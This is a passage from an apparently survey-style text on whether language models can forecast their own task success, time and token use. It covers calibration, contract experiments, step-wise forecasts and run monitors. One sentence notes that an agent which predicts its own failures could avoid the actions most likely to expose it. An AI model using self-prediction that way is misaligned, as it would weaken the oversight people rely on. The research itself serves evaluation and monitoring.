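### A forecast trained on the model's own results

Research on advance forecasts by language models goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). They added an output to the network and trained it to predict whether the model's own answers would be correct, rather than asking the model to state the probability in words. If a model answers a trivia question correctly in 7 of 10 tries, the ideal P(IK)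 for that question is 0.7.

The models predicted P(IK) well on the kind of question they were trained on. Models trained only on trivia could also predict, to a significant extent, which arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems they would get right, but their probabilities for these problems were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, or a useful hint for a maths problem, although the models had been trained on questions without such material.

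Kadavath and colleagues saw that a model might be learning how hard a question is for any model, rather than whether it can answer the question itself. So they compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's. There was also weak evidence that a model's forecasts carried over better to new kinds of question when it had trained on its own results. The forecasts therefore contained some self-knowledge, but perhaps not much.

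Most of the 2022 experiments used networks trained only to predict text, the largest with 52 billion parameters, while today's models go through much more training as assistants. The questions in those experiments had short answers, but current tests include software tasks that take many steps. Researchers now usually ask for the forecast in ordinary language, which works with any model a company sells but doesn't fit the forecast to results. P(IK) was fitted to results, as a performance profile is, and in that respect it is closer to one than most later methods are.

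### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts for the 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench, a standard programming test. They used models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Within each family, they ranked the models by average score on four general benchmarks to see whether stronger models predict their own success better.

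All the models were overconfident. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts contained some information about which problems they could solve. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest to the strongest, and AUROC appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

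Falling overconfidence is weak evidence that a model predicts its own success better. A model that always gives itself a 0.9 chance of success and solves 40 percent of the problems has an overconfidence of 0.5. If its successor gives the same forecast but solves 60 percent, overconfidence falls to 0.3. The rise in AUROC among the Claude models can't come about this way, because a constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5 at any success rate.

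### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in sequence, each for one BigCodeBench problem. For each contract, the model gave its probability of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had earned or lost $1. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation, so the model had a record of its own performance.

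The contracts came from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that none had solved. The researchers ran one trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine problems, each solvable or unsolvable. (They adjusted the problems slightly for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and a model would break even by accepting everything or by declining everything. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

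Let *a* be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and *b* the share of unsolvable ones. Then

expected profit per contract = 0.5 (*a* − *b*)

A model that accepts 95 percent of the solvable contracts and 90 percent of the others makes $0.025 per contract. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70 percent of the solvable contracts and 30 percent of the others, it makes $0.20 per contract.

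Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly the same way as Agent B with a higher threshold, by making better use of the discrimination it already had. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it was offered, which is the right share, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, and its forecasts fell only somewhat. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

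The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience. Stronger models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. AUROC rose a little between the first contract and the ninth for most models but fell for several smaller ones. Every model's average forecast was still above 0.5 at the end.

The instructions may have contributed to the improvement. They were to decline contracts when in doubt, and they described a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. All the models had the same instructions, so the instructions don't explain why only some models adapted, but a model without them might adapt less.

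The choice of problems also limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. Every solvable problem was one that all the models could solve, so a model could score perfectly by recognising which problems are hard for language models in general. Problems that some models solve and others don't would test whether a model can recognise its own strengths.

Better self-prediction also matters for estimating misuse risk, because an agent that can predict which actions would fail can avoid the ones most likely to expose it.

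### Results from 2026

Suvarna and colleagues asked models to forecast in advance whether they would succeed on the two collections of command-line tasks used earlier to measure repeated attempts. Each model's average forecast is roughly its success rate plus its overconfidence.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Overconfidence | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | OpenThoughts-TBLite | 42.0% | 38 points | 80% |
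| Tmax-9B | OpenThoughts-TBLite | 55.1% | 22 points | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | OpenThoughts-TBLite | 72.8% | 13 points | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6% | 41 points | 63% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 31.5% | 24 points | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.3% | 15 points | 77% |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder collection, though by less than their success rates fell. The forecasts therefore responded to the difficulty of the tasks, but much less to the ability of the model. On TBLite, GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its average forecast was only about 6 points higher.

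Forecast accuracy varied across two tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. On one, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18 percent chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96 percent and succeeded 29 times. On the other, both models forecast 88 percent, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times out of 32 and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. A forecaster that gave the model's overall success rate, *s*, for every task would have a Brier score of *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 for the three models. This constant forecast would have scored slightly better than GLM-5.2's forecasts and much better than Qwen3.5-9B's. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast because it uses the success rate on the same tasks, and a rate from earlier tasks would fit less well. A constant forecast also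 can't help anyone choose between tasks.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports tests of three models on 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In one test, the models estimated the probability of success after the work was finished. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73 percent but had succeeded on 35 percent of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent and had succeeded on 22 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 percent and had succeeded on 27 percent. These estimates aren't directly comparable with advance forecasts because they concern completed work, but the models were at least as overconfident as many models were before starting.

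### Why the forecasts are too high

One possible explanation is that a language model has no record of its past results to consult. The P(IK) forecast supports this explanation, because it was based on such a record and succeeded on familiar kinds of question.

The contract experiment supplied the missing record, so it partly tests whether that record was all a model lacked. If it was, forecasts should have moved towards 50 percent as results came in, though not necessarily all the way within nine contracts. Suppose a model starts with a forecast of 0.8 and gives it as much weight as ten observed tasks. After four successes and four failures, it should expect to succeed with probability (8 + 4) / (10 + 8) = 0.67, so some remaining overconfidence is reasonable. But GPT 4.1's forecasts barely moved, which means it made almost no use of the relevant evidence it had.

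Another explanation is that training rewards confidence. Developers often train assistants on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and people may prefer the more confident one. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that adjusting a single number, the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated again. This adjustment makes all the probabilities less extreme by the same rule. With two options, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a probability of 0.95 becomes about 0.81. The success of such a simple correction suggests that the training had exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. However, these were probabilities of choosing an answer, and a model's stated forecast about a long task may behave differently.

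Benchmarks could have a similar effect. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model should always guess. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that current training and leaderboards don't produce models that take account of risk.

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B trained further on command-line tasks, so comparing the two gives a small check on how training affects forecasts. On TBLite, Tmax-9B's success rate is 13 points higher and its average forecast is about 3 points lower. Learning to complete more tasks did not make this model more confident, and most of the fall in overconfidence came from better performance. A proper test of the explanation would compare the same model's advance forecasts before and after it learns from human judgements.

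The wording of the question can matter too. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration when a model saw lettered options, and much worse calibration when they replaced one option with "none of the above". Calibration improved when they showed the model a few worked examples first. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on whether models can act on their own confidence, also found differences between multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

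It is less clear that wording explains overconfidence about tasks. Barkan and colleagues' prompt stressed the consequences of a mistake and Suvarna and colleagues' didn't, yet every model in both experiments was overconfident. The experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much difference the warning made. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same models the same questions while varying the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models' reported confidence hardly changed.

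A simpler and better explanation for the narrow gap between the forecasts of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B is that both models judge mainly how hard a task looks. Models that do this will give similar forecasts when they read the same description, so the weaker model will be more overconfident even if both learned to express themselves in the same way.

### Whether the stated number guides the choice

A sceptic could object that these results show only what a model writes when asked for a percentage. The model might write "85%" because such numbers often follow such questions, while something else in the network determines what it does. In that case, overconfident forecasts could be harmless, and correcting them might not improve the model's decisions.

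Barkan and colleagues reply with evidence from the models' choices in the contract experiment. If the forecasts guide decisions, a model should accept contracts when its forecast chance of success is above some threshold and decline the rest. A rational agent's threshold may depend on how much money it has, so they grouped the contracts by the model's profit at the time and found the threshold that best fitted each group. For every model, these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

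How much this agreement shows depends on how often the model accepts contracts. If a model accepts 95 percent of them, a threshold of zero will match 95 percent of its decisions, whatever its forecasts. If it accepts about half, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to do, forecasts unrelated to its choices would predict only about half of them, so near-perfect agreement is good evidence of a link. But the model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written. Such a link would not prove that the same number would guide its choice if nobody had asked for a forecast.

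They also worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold *p*, an agent with profit *w* should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If *u* is the value it places on each level of profit, then

*p* *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 fixes all the other values. If the threshold at zero profit is 0.7, for example, *u*(−1) is about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues found that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent should, and was averse to risk.

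The finding about valuing more money is weaker than it sounds. The equation can be rearranged as

*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

The factor in the first brackets is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar always has positive value, and no set of thresholds in that range could have failed the test. The evidence for rational choice therefore rests on the agreement between forecasts and decisions.

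Apparent risk aversion has another possible explanation. Suppose a model's forecasts of 0.8 come true half the time, and it accepts only contracts with a forecast above 0.8. If every contract pays $1 for success and has a $1 penalty for failure, the model could be making these choices because it treats its forecasts as accurate and is averse to losses, or because it is indifferent to risk and treats a stated 0.8 as an even chance.

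Changing the penalty is a harder test, because an agent that acts on its confidence should want to be surer when mistakes are worse. Wang and colleagues tried this with exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points, and declining to answer scored 0. Answering with confidence *c* is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)*λ* on average, so a model should answer only if

*c* ≥ *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

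This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The table gives results, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The last two columns show average points, scaled to the size of the penalty, for the model's own decisions and for those a program made by applying the formula to the model's stated confidence.

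| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit the formula | Points, own decisions | Points, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

GPT-5-nano gave itself about an even chance of being right on average, but it still answered when the penalty required it to be at least 91 percent sure, so its choices didn't follow its stated confidence. Even with the formula, all ten models scored below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question. Most of the gain from the formula on these questions therefore probably came from answering less often, though Wang and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the stated confidence is often useful.

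The two sets of results are compatible. Barkan and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed and showed that models prefer contracts for which they forecast a higher chance of success. Wang and colleagues showed that models don't become choosier as the penalty for a mistake rises. A model could do both if its threshold stayed roughly the same regardless of the penalty. The settings also differ. Wang and colleagues' models reported their confidence in an answer instead of forecasting success in advance, and training may have given them a stronger habit of answering exam questions than of accepting contracts.

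*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares a model's reported confidence with both the correctness of its answer and its later decision to stand by it. The model first answers a question and reports its confidence, then either commits to the answer or replies that it doesn't know. Reported confidence tracked this decision more closely than it tracked correctness. This partly supports Barkan and colleagues, since the report is connected to what the model does, but the report is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

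A tester could combine these experiments by offering the same contracts with penalties of $1, $5 and $20. A risk-neutral model that acted on its forecasts would accept a contract only when its forecast chance of success was above 0.5, 0.83 and 0.95 respectively. If the model's threshold rose by similar steps but was always too high, that would suggest that it was averse to risk or acted as if its forecasts overestimated its chances. If the threshold stayed the same at every penalty, the forecasts would at best rank the contracts, and the user would have to decide how many to accept.

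## Whether a language model's forecast improves as it works

Before a task starts, a model can base its forecast only on the task description and whatever it can look up. Halfway through a coding task, it has also read the relevant files, changed some of them and perhaps seen a test fail, so it should be able to predict the outcome better. A useful monitor should get better at telling which runs will succeed and which will fail as this evidence comes in.

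Growing more cautious isn't enough, because lowering every forecast by the same amount reduces overconfidence but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### Forecasts after every step

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each task. After each call, it gave the probability that it would fix the fault with the calls it had left, and it gave one more forecast after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent that they would judge the accuracy of its forecasts, not its success at the task.

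The tests covered five OpenAI models (counting GPT 5.1 with and without reasoning as two) and five Claude models. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Discrimination rose during the work for every OpenAI model except GPT 5.1 with reasoning. For the Sonnet models, it rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting value.

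The Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. For example, suppose a successful run and a failing run both start with a forecast of 0.70. After ten calls the successful run is at 0.90 and the failing one at 0.75, so the forecasts distinguish them well. After fifty calls the failing run has also reached 0.90, and the forecasts no longer distinguish them.

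The late part of each curve is harder to interpret because many runs had ended by then. When an agent submitted its work early, Barkan and colleagues used its last forecast for all the remaining steps. By step 60, they were therefore comparing forecasts about finished work with forecasts from agents that were still struggling.

Several Sonnet models distinguished their successes from their failures much better after reflecting on the work they had submitted. But only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to do better because their training might encourage them to notice and correct mistakes, but these models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

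### Forecasts from a second agent

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* describes a similar experiment in which a second agent, running the same model as the first, made the forecasts. The 100 tasks were drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro and needed changes to about four files on average. The second agent made a forecast before the work started, when it could read the project's files but not run or change anything. It also made forecasts from the record of the work after 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps, and from the finished code changes (the patch). The table shows its average forecast and AUROC at each stage. The last row is for a reviewer told to look for bugs.

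| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 25% of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% of the steps | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% of the steps | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
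| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All three models became less confident during the run, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet". For GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude, this drop in confidence was almost useless for predicting failure, because it was about as large on successful runs as on failed ones. Claude's forecasts even fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded (46 points) than on the runs that failed (38 points). By the last checkpoint, its average forecast was below its actual success rate. A user who stopped every run with a forecast under 50 percent would have stopped most of the runs, whether or not they were going to succeed.

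Gemini's AUROC did rise, from 0.49 to 0.64, but this may be partly luck. Gemini succeeded on only 22 of the 100 tasks, and with so few successes, random guessing would often score anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64.

For all three models, the forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary reviews after it, by 0.02 to 0.09. None of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, the 95 percent interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch did not clearly help.

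The researchers suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45 percent chance of success because it doubted that the agent would find the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82 percent, but the patch failed.

Another experiment tested whether models favour their own work by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each judge 25 patches from each model. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both judges may just have preferred GPT-5.2-Codex's patches because that model succeeded more often. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

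### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

An ordinary reviewer estimates the probability that the patch is correct. The bug-finding reviewer does the same, but first has to search for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail. In one task, where the patch also failed, a book catalogue's search results had to include a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave 85 percent. The bug-finding reviewer traced the new field through the later code and gave 25 percent, because it found a function that would leave the field out of the results.

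Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. It may have found real faults in the bad patches, or the instruction may have lowered its forecasts for every patch. To tell which, the researchers compared how far the forecasts fell on patches that worked and on patches that didn't.

| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches | Change in AUROC |
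|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by almost the same amount on good and bad patches, so the new prompt added no information. Platt scaling can lower the original forecasts instead, using a record of past results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated forecasts into observed success rates. This reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further on the bad patches, as they should if the reviewer had found real faults. But neither difference is statistically significant, so the evidence for a real gain is only suggestive.

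Even the bug-finding forecasts had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of each model's overall success rate. They scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 for the three models, in the order of the table, while the constant forecasts would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The extra scrutiny also raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

A user can also combine the forecast from before the work with the estimate from the ordinary review after it. Taking the lower of the two probabilities improved calibration. Taking the higher gave the best discrimination for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.65, but also the greatest overconfidence. A user might therefore take the higher to rank patches for human review and the lower to get a better-calibrated probability.

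### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments found opposite trends for Claude models and different ones for OpenAI models.

| | Barkan and colleagues | *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The agent doing the work | A second agent using the same model |
| Timing | After every tool call | At 25, 50 and 75% of the steps |
| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |
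| Claude models | Sonnet models grew more confident | Opus 4.5 grew less confident |
| OpenAI models | Discrimination rose for most | Discrimination stayed near chance |

The most important difference is probably who makes the forecast. The working agent chose the approach, and the conversation it reads is full of its own reasons for thinking it is right. The second agent had no part in the work and is prompted to judge whether the approach is sound and whether there are signs of confusion. It may also mistake unfinished work for failing work. Claude's average forecast rose from 17 percent at the last checkpoint to 61 percent when the second agent saw a complete patch, which is hard to explain if the earlier doubt was about real faults.

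The experiments also used different models and tasks of different difficulty, and neither varied the forecaster alone. Someone could do so by asking a second agent for forecasts at the same steps in saved runs from the first experiment. The checkpoints would need to be at fixed numbers of steps, because a live monitor can't know that a run is 25 percent complete until it has ended, and so couldn't use the second experiment's schedule.

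### When the evidence arrives

Forecasts made partway through could also be poor because the run does not yet contain much evidence of how it will turn out. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded five models' confidence at every step as the models searched the web to answer hard research questions. Averaged over models and question sets, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 at 90 percent, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step.

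They attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, one of the question sets, 87 percent of runs contained at least one switch. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The fourth search, where its confidence was lowest, led to the right man.

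For one model, GLM-4.7, the AUROC on BrowseComp rose from 0.49–0.57 just before the last switch to 0.74–0.82 five steps after it, depending on question difficulty. This fits the explanation, but the later forecasts were also closer to the end of the run, so they may have improved because the agent had found an answer it could check.

One weakness of the main measure is that its prompt asked how likely the next step was to produce useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts with one model, asking about the final answer either while the agent worked or in a separate call. Confidence was still a poor guide until near the end, which suggests that the way of asking doesn't explain the pattern.

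On command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, confidence was more informative at the halfway point, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files and so commit an agent to its approach, whereas web searches change nothing. Consistent with this, they found fewer switches on these tasks. However, one model's AUROC was already 0.76 after a fifth of the run and rose only to 0.78 by the halfway point. Its confidence may have reflected the difficulty of the tasks early on and gained little from the work that followed.

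### A hard task or a bad run

A forecast can have a high AUROC because it separates easy tasks from hard ones, even if it uses no information about how each run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second task once. A forecaster could get a high AUROC on these runs by giving 0.9 to every run of the first task and 0.1 to every run of the second, without looking at any of them.

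The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a success on the first task is paired with a failure on the second, and the forecaster ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task, so the forecasts tie and each pair counts as half. The forecaster ranks the last pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. If the tester compares only runs of the same task, the AUROC is 0.5.

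In both experiments with SWE-bench tasks, each model attempted each task only once, so every pair of attempts compared two different tasks. When an OpenAI model's AUROC rose in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, its later forecasts may have better reflected how hard each task was, or how badly its own attempt was going. A hard task is a reason to give up or ask a person for help, but starting again makes sense only if the attempt itself is going badly.

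### Monitors fitted to past runs

A classical monitor gets its update rule from measured runs, for example as a dynamic performance profile. A language model has no such rule, so its forecasts could be poor because it uses the evidence badly or because the evidence doesn't exist. Researchers can help distinguish these causes by fitting a monitor to a large record of coding runs.

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and agent software. The monitors judged each run after 20,000 tokens, counting both the agent's text and the output of its tools. In the largest collection, 88 percent of the runs still active at that point had tried a test and 33 percent had edited code. One monitor counted actions such as edits and repeated commands. Another was a small language model trained on pairs of runs from the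 same task, one successful and one failed. On comparisons between runs of the same task, both monitors had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level.

On the largest collection, the action counts became slightly more informative later in the runs, reaching 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23 percent of runs were still active. Horvitz and colleagues' decision tree did much better on a solver's runs on a single grid, but it was trained on thousands of runs of that same problem, whereas the coding monitors were tested on projects that were not in their training data.

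Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar result with seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified. Monitors that read the first 20 steps had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on the share of 16 other models that had failed the task reached 0.92. Adding the monitors' output made no measurable difference once this score and the model's identity were included.

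In an older collection where two Llama models attempted each task at least four times, Shi and Assunção attributed 42 percent of the variation in results to differences between runs by the same model on the same task. Retrying could therefore turn many failures into successes, if something could identify the failing runs in time. Language models forecast poorly early in a coding task, and the lack of a record of past results can't fully explain this, because monitors with a very large record were no better at telling apart two attempts at the same task. However, these monitors used simple counts or small networks, and a more capable monitor might detect more.

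Srinivasan and colleagues also simulated an agent that acts on such forecasts, by replaying the recorded runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. One policy restarted a run if its forecast after 20,000 tokens was below the median, and another restarted the same share of runs at random. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent software and model | Always continue | Restart by forecast | Restart at random |
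|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing the run was best every time. A restart throws away 20,000 tokens of work, and a new attempt that needs 60,000 can't finish with the 55,000 that remain. Restarts helped the timetabling solver because most of its runs finished quickly, but almost no coding run finishes within 20,000 tokens, so a new attempt is unlikely to succeed quickly. Where restarts guided by forecasts beat random ones, nearly all of the gain came from stopping runs on hard tasks, which were less likely to succeed anyway.

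Forecasts would have to be much better before stopping runs early would be worthwhile. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early stopping under a fixed token budget helps only when the monitor's AUROC on runs of the same task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

Restarting a run can help more when the new attempt keeps some of the old work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor whose alarm threshold limits the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' account of that work, a 5 percent limit saved 15 to 20 percent of the tokens. With a 25 percent limit, one model's success rate rose from 66.6 to 71.8 percent when the new attempt received the old one's edits, but only to 66.8 percent when it started from scratch.

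### Fitting the model's own forecast

A developer can also fit the working agent's own forecasts to its results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of household tasks in a text-based game. If the agent states a probability *c* and the run's outcome *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this part of the reward is

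reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

The agent scores highest on average when it forecasts its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.84 on average and a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.48.

All four versions of the method raised the AUROC over the first three steps, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the improvement came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, training did not detectably change the AUROC, which was 0.61 without it and between 0.59 and 0.66 with it. In a second game, TextWorld, training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over the whole run.

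Hathidara also tested a forecaster that only counted steps and lowered its confidence with each one. Over whole runs, it distinguished successes from failures at least as well as the trained agent did, because failed runs in the household game last longer and a late step is therefore more likely to belong to a failure. Over the first three steps, it did no better than guessing. A tester who pools early and late steps can therefore mistake a count of steps for a better forecast.

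## Asking a language model how much time or text a task will take

An agent that plans with a performance profile must know how much computing it can do in the time available. The delivery van's planner runs on one computer, so its designers can measure its speed once. A language model usually runs on a company's servers, and its speed depends on the hardware and the number of other users, neither of which it can observe. Its tools also take time to respond. Roughly,

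duration = tokens generated × seconds per token + time spent waiting for tools

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of a model writing 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card. A model that predicted the length of its answer perfectly could therefore be wrong about the time by a factor of five. Language models also have no internal clock, so they can work out the time only from text they have received, such as the dates in a file listing or the output of a clock command.

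### Estimates in seconds

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing haikus, summarising documents and fixing bugs. Each model estimated how many seconds a task would take, then did the task while a timer ran.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

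GPT-5's estimates were far too long, but they accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in its actual times. Qwen3-8B's median ratio between estimated and actual time was the closest to 1, but its estimates were not significantly correlated with its actual times, so they were almost no help in predicting which tasks would take longer.

An estimate can also become more accurate without the model getting better at estimating. GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times the actual duration with minimal reasoning and 3.8 times with high reasoning effort. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning making the runs longer, and so closer to the estimates.

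The models could easily tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, because one often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore selected 26 pairs that were difficult to rank, including 11 in which the task labelled harder was quicker. In one of these, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which was labelled easier, took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only 2 of the 11 pairs. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judged duration by how hard a task sounded.

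This is weak evidence. A model that was guessing would do that badly about 3 percent of the time, but if four models guessed independently, there would be a 12 percent chance that at least one would do that badly. The other three models got five or six pairs right. The two durations also differed by less than 10 percent in four of the pairs.

### Forecasting longer runs

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on much longer work. It used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. It measured three skills separately: forecasting how long a task will take, estimating afterwards how long it took, and working for a requested time. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each model ran in its developer's agent software and could check the time while it worked.

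To test forecasting, they asked each agent how many minutes a task would take, then timed a separate run with no time limit. They expressed each error as the factor by which the forecast was too high or too low. The averages in the table are geometric means, which suit ratios.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts too high | Average of forecast ÷ runtime | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
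| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9× |
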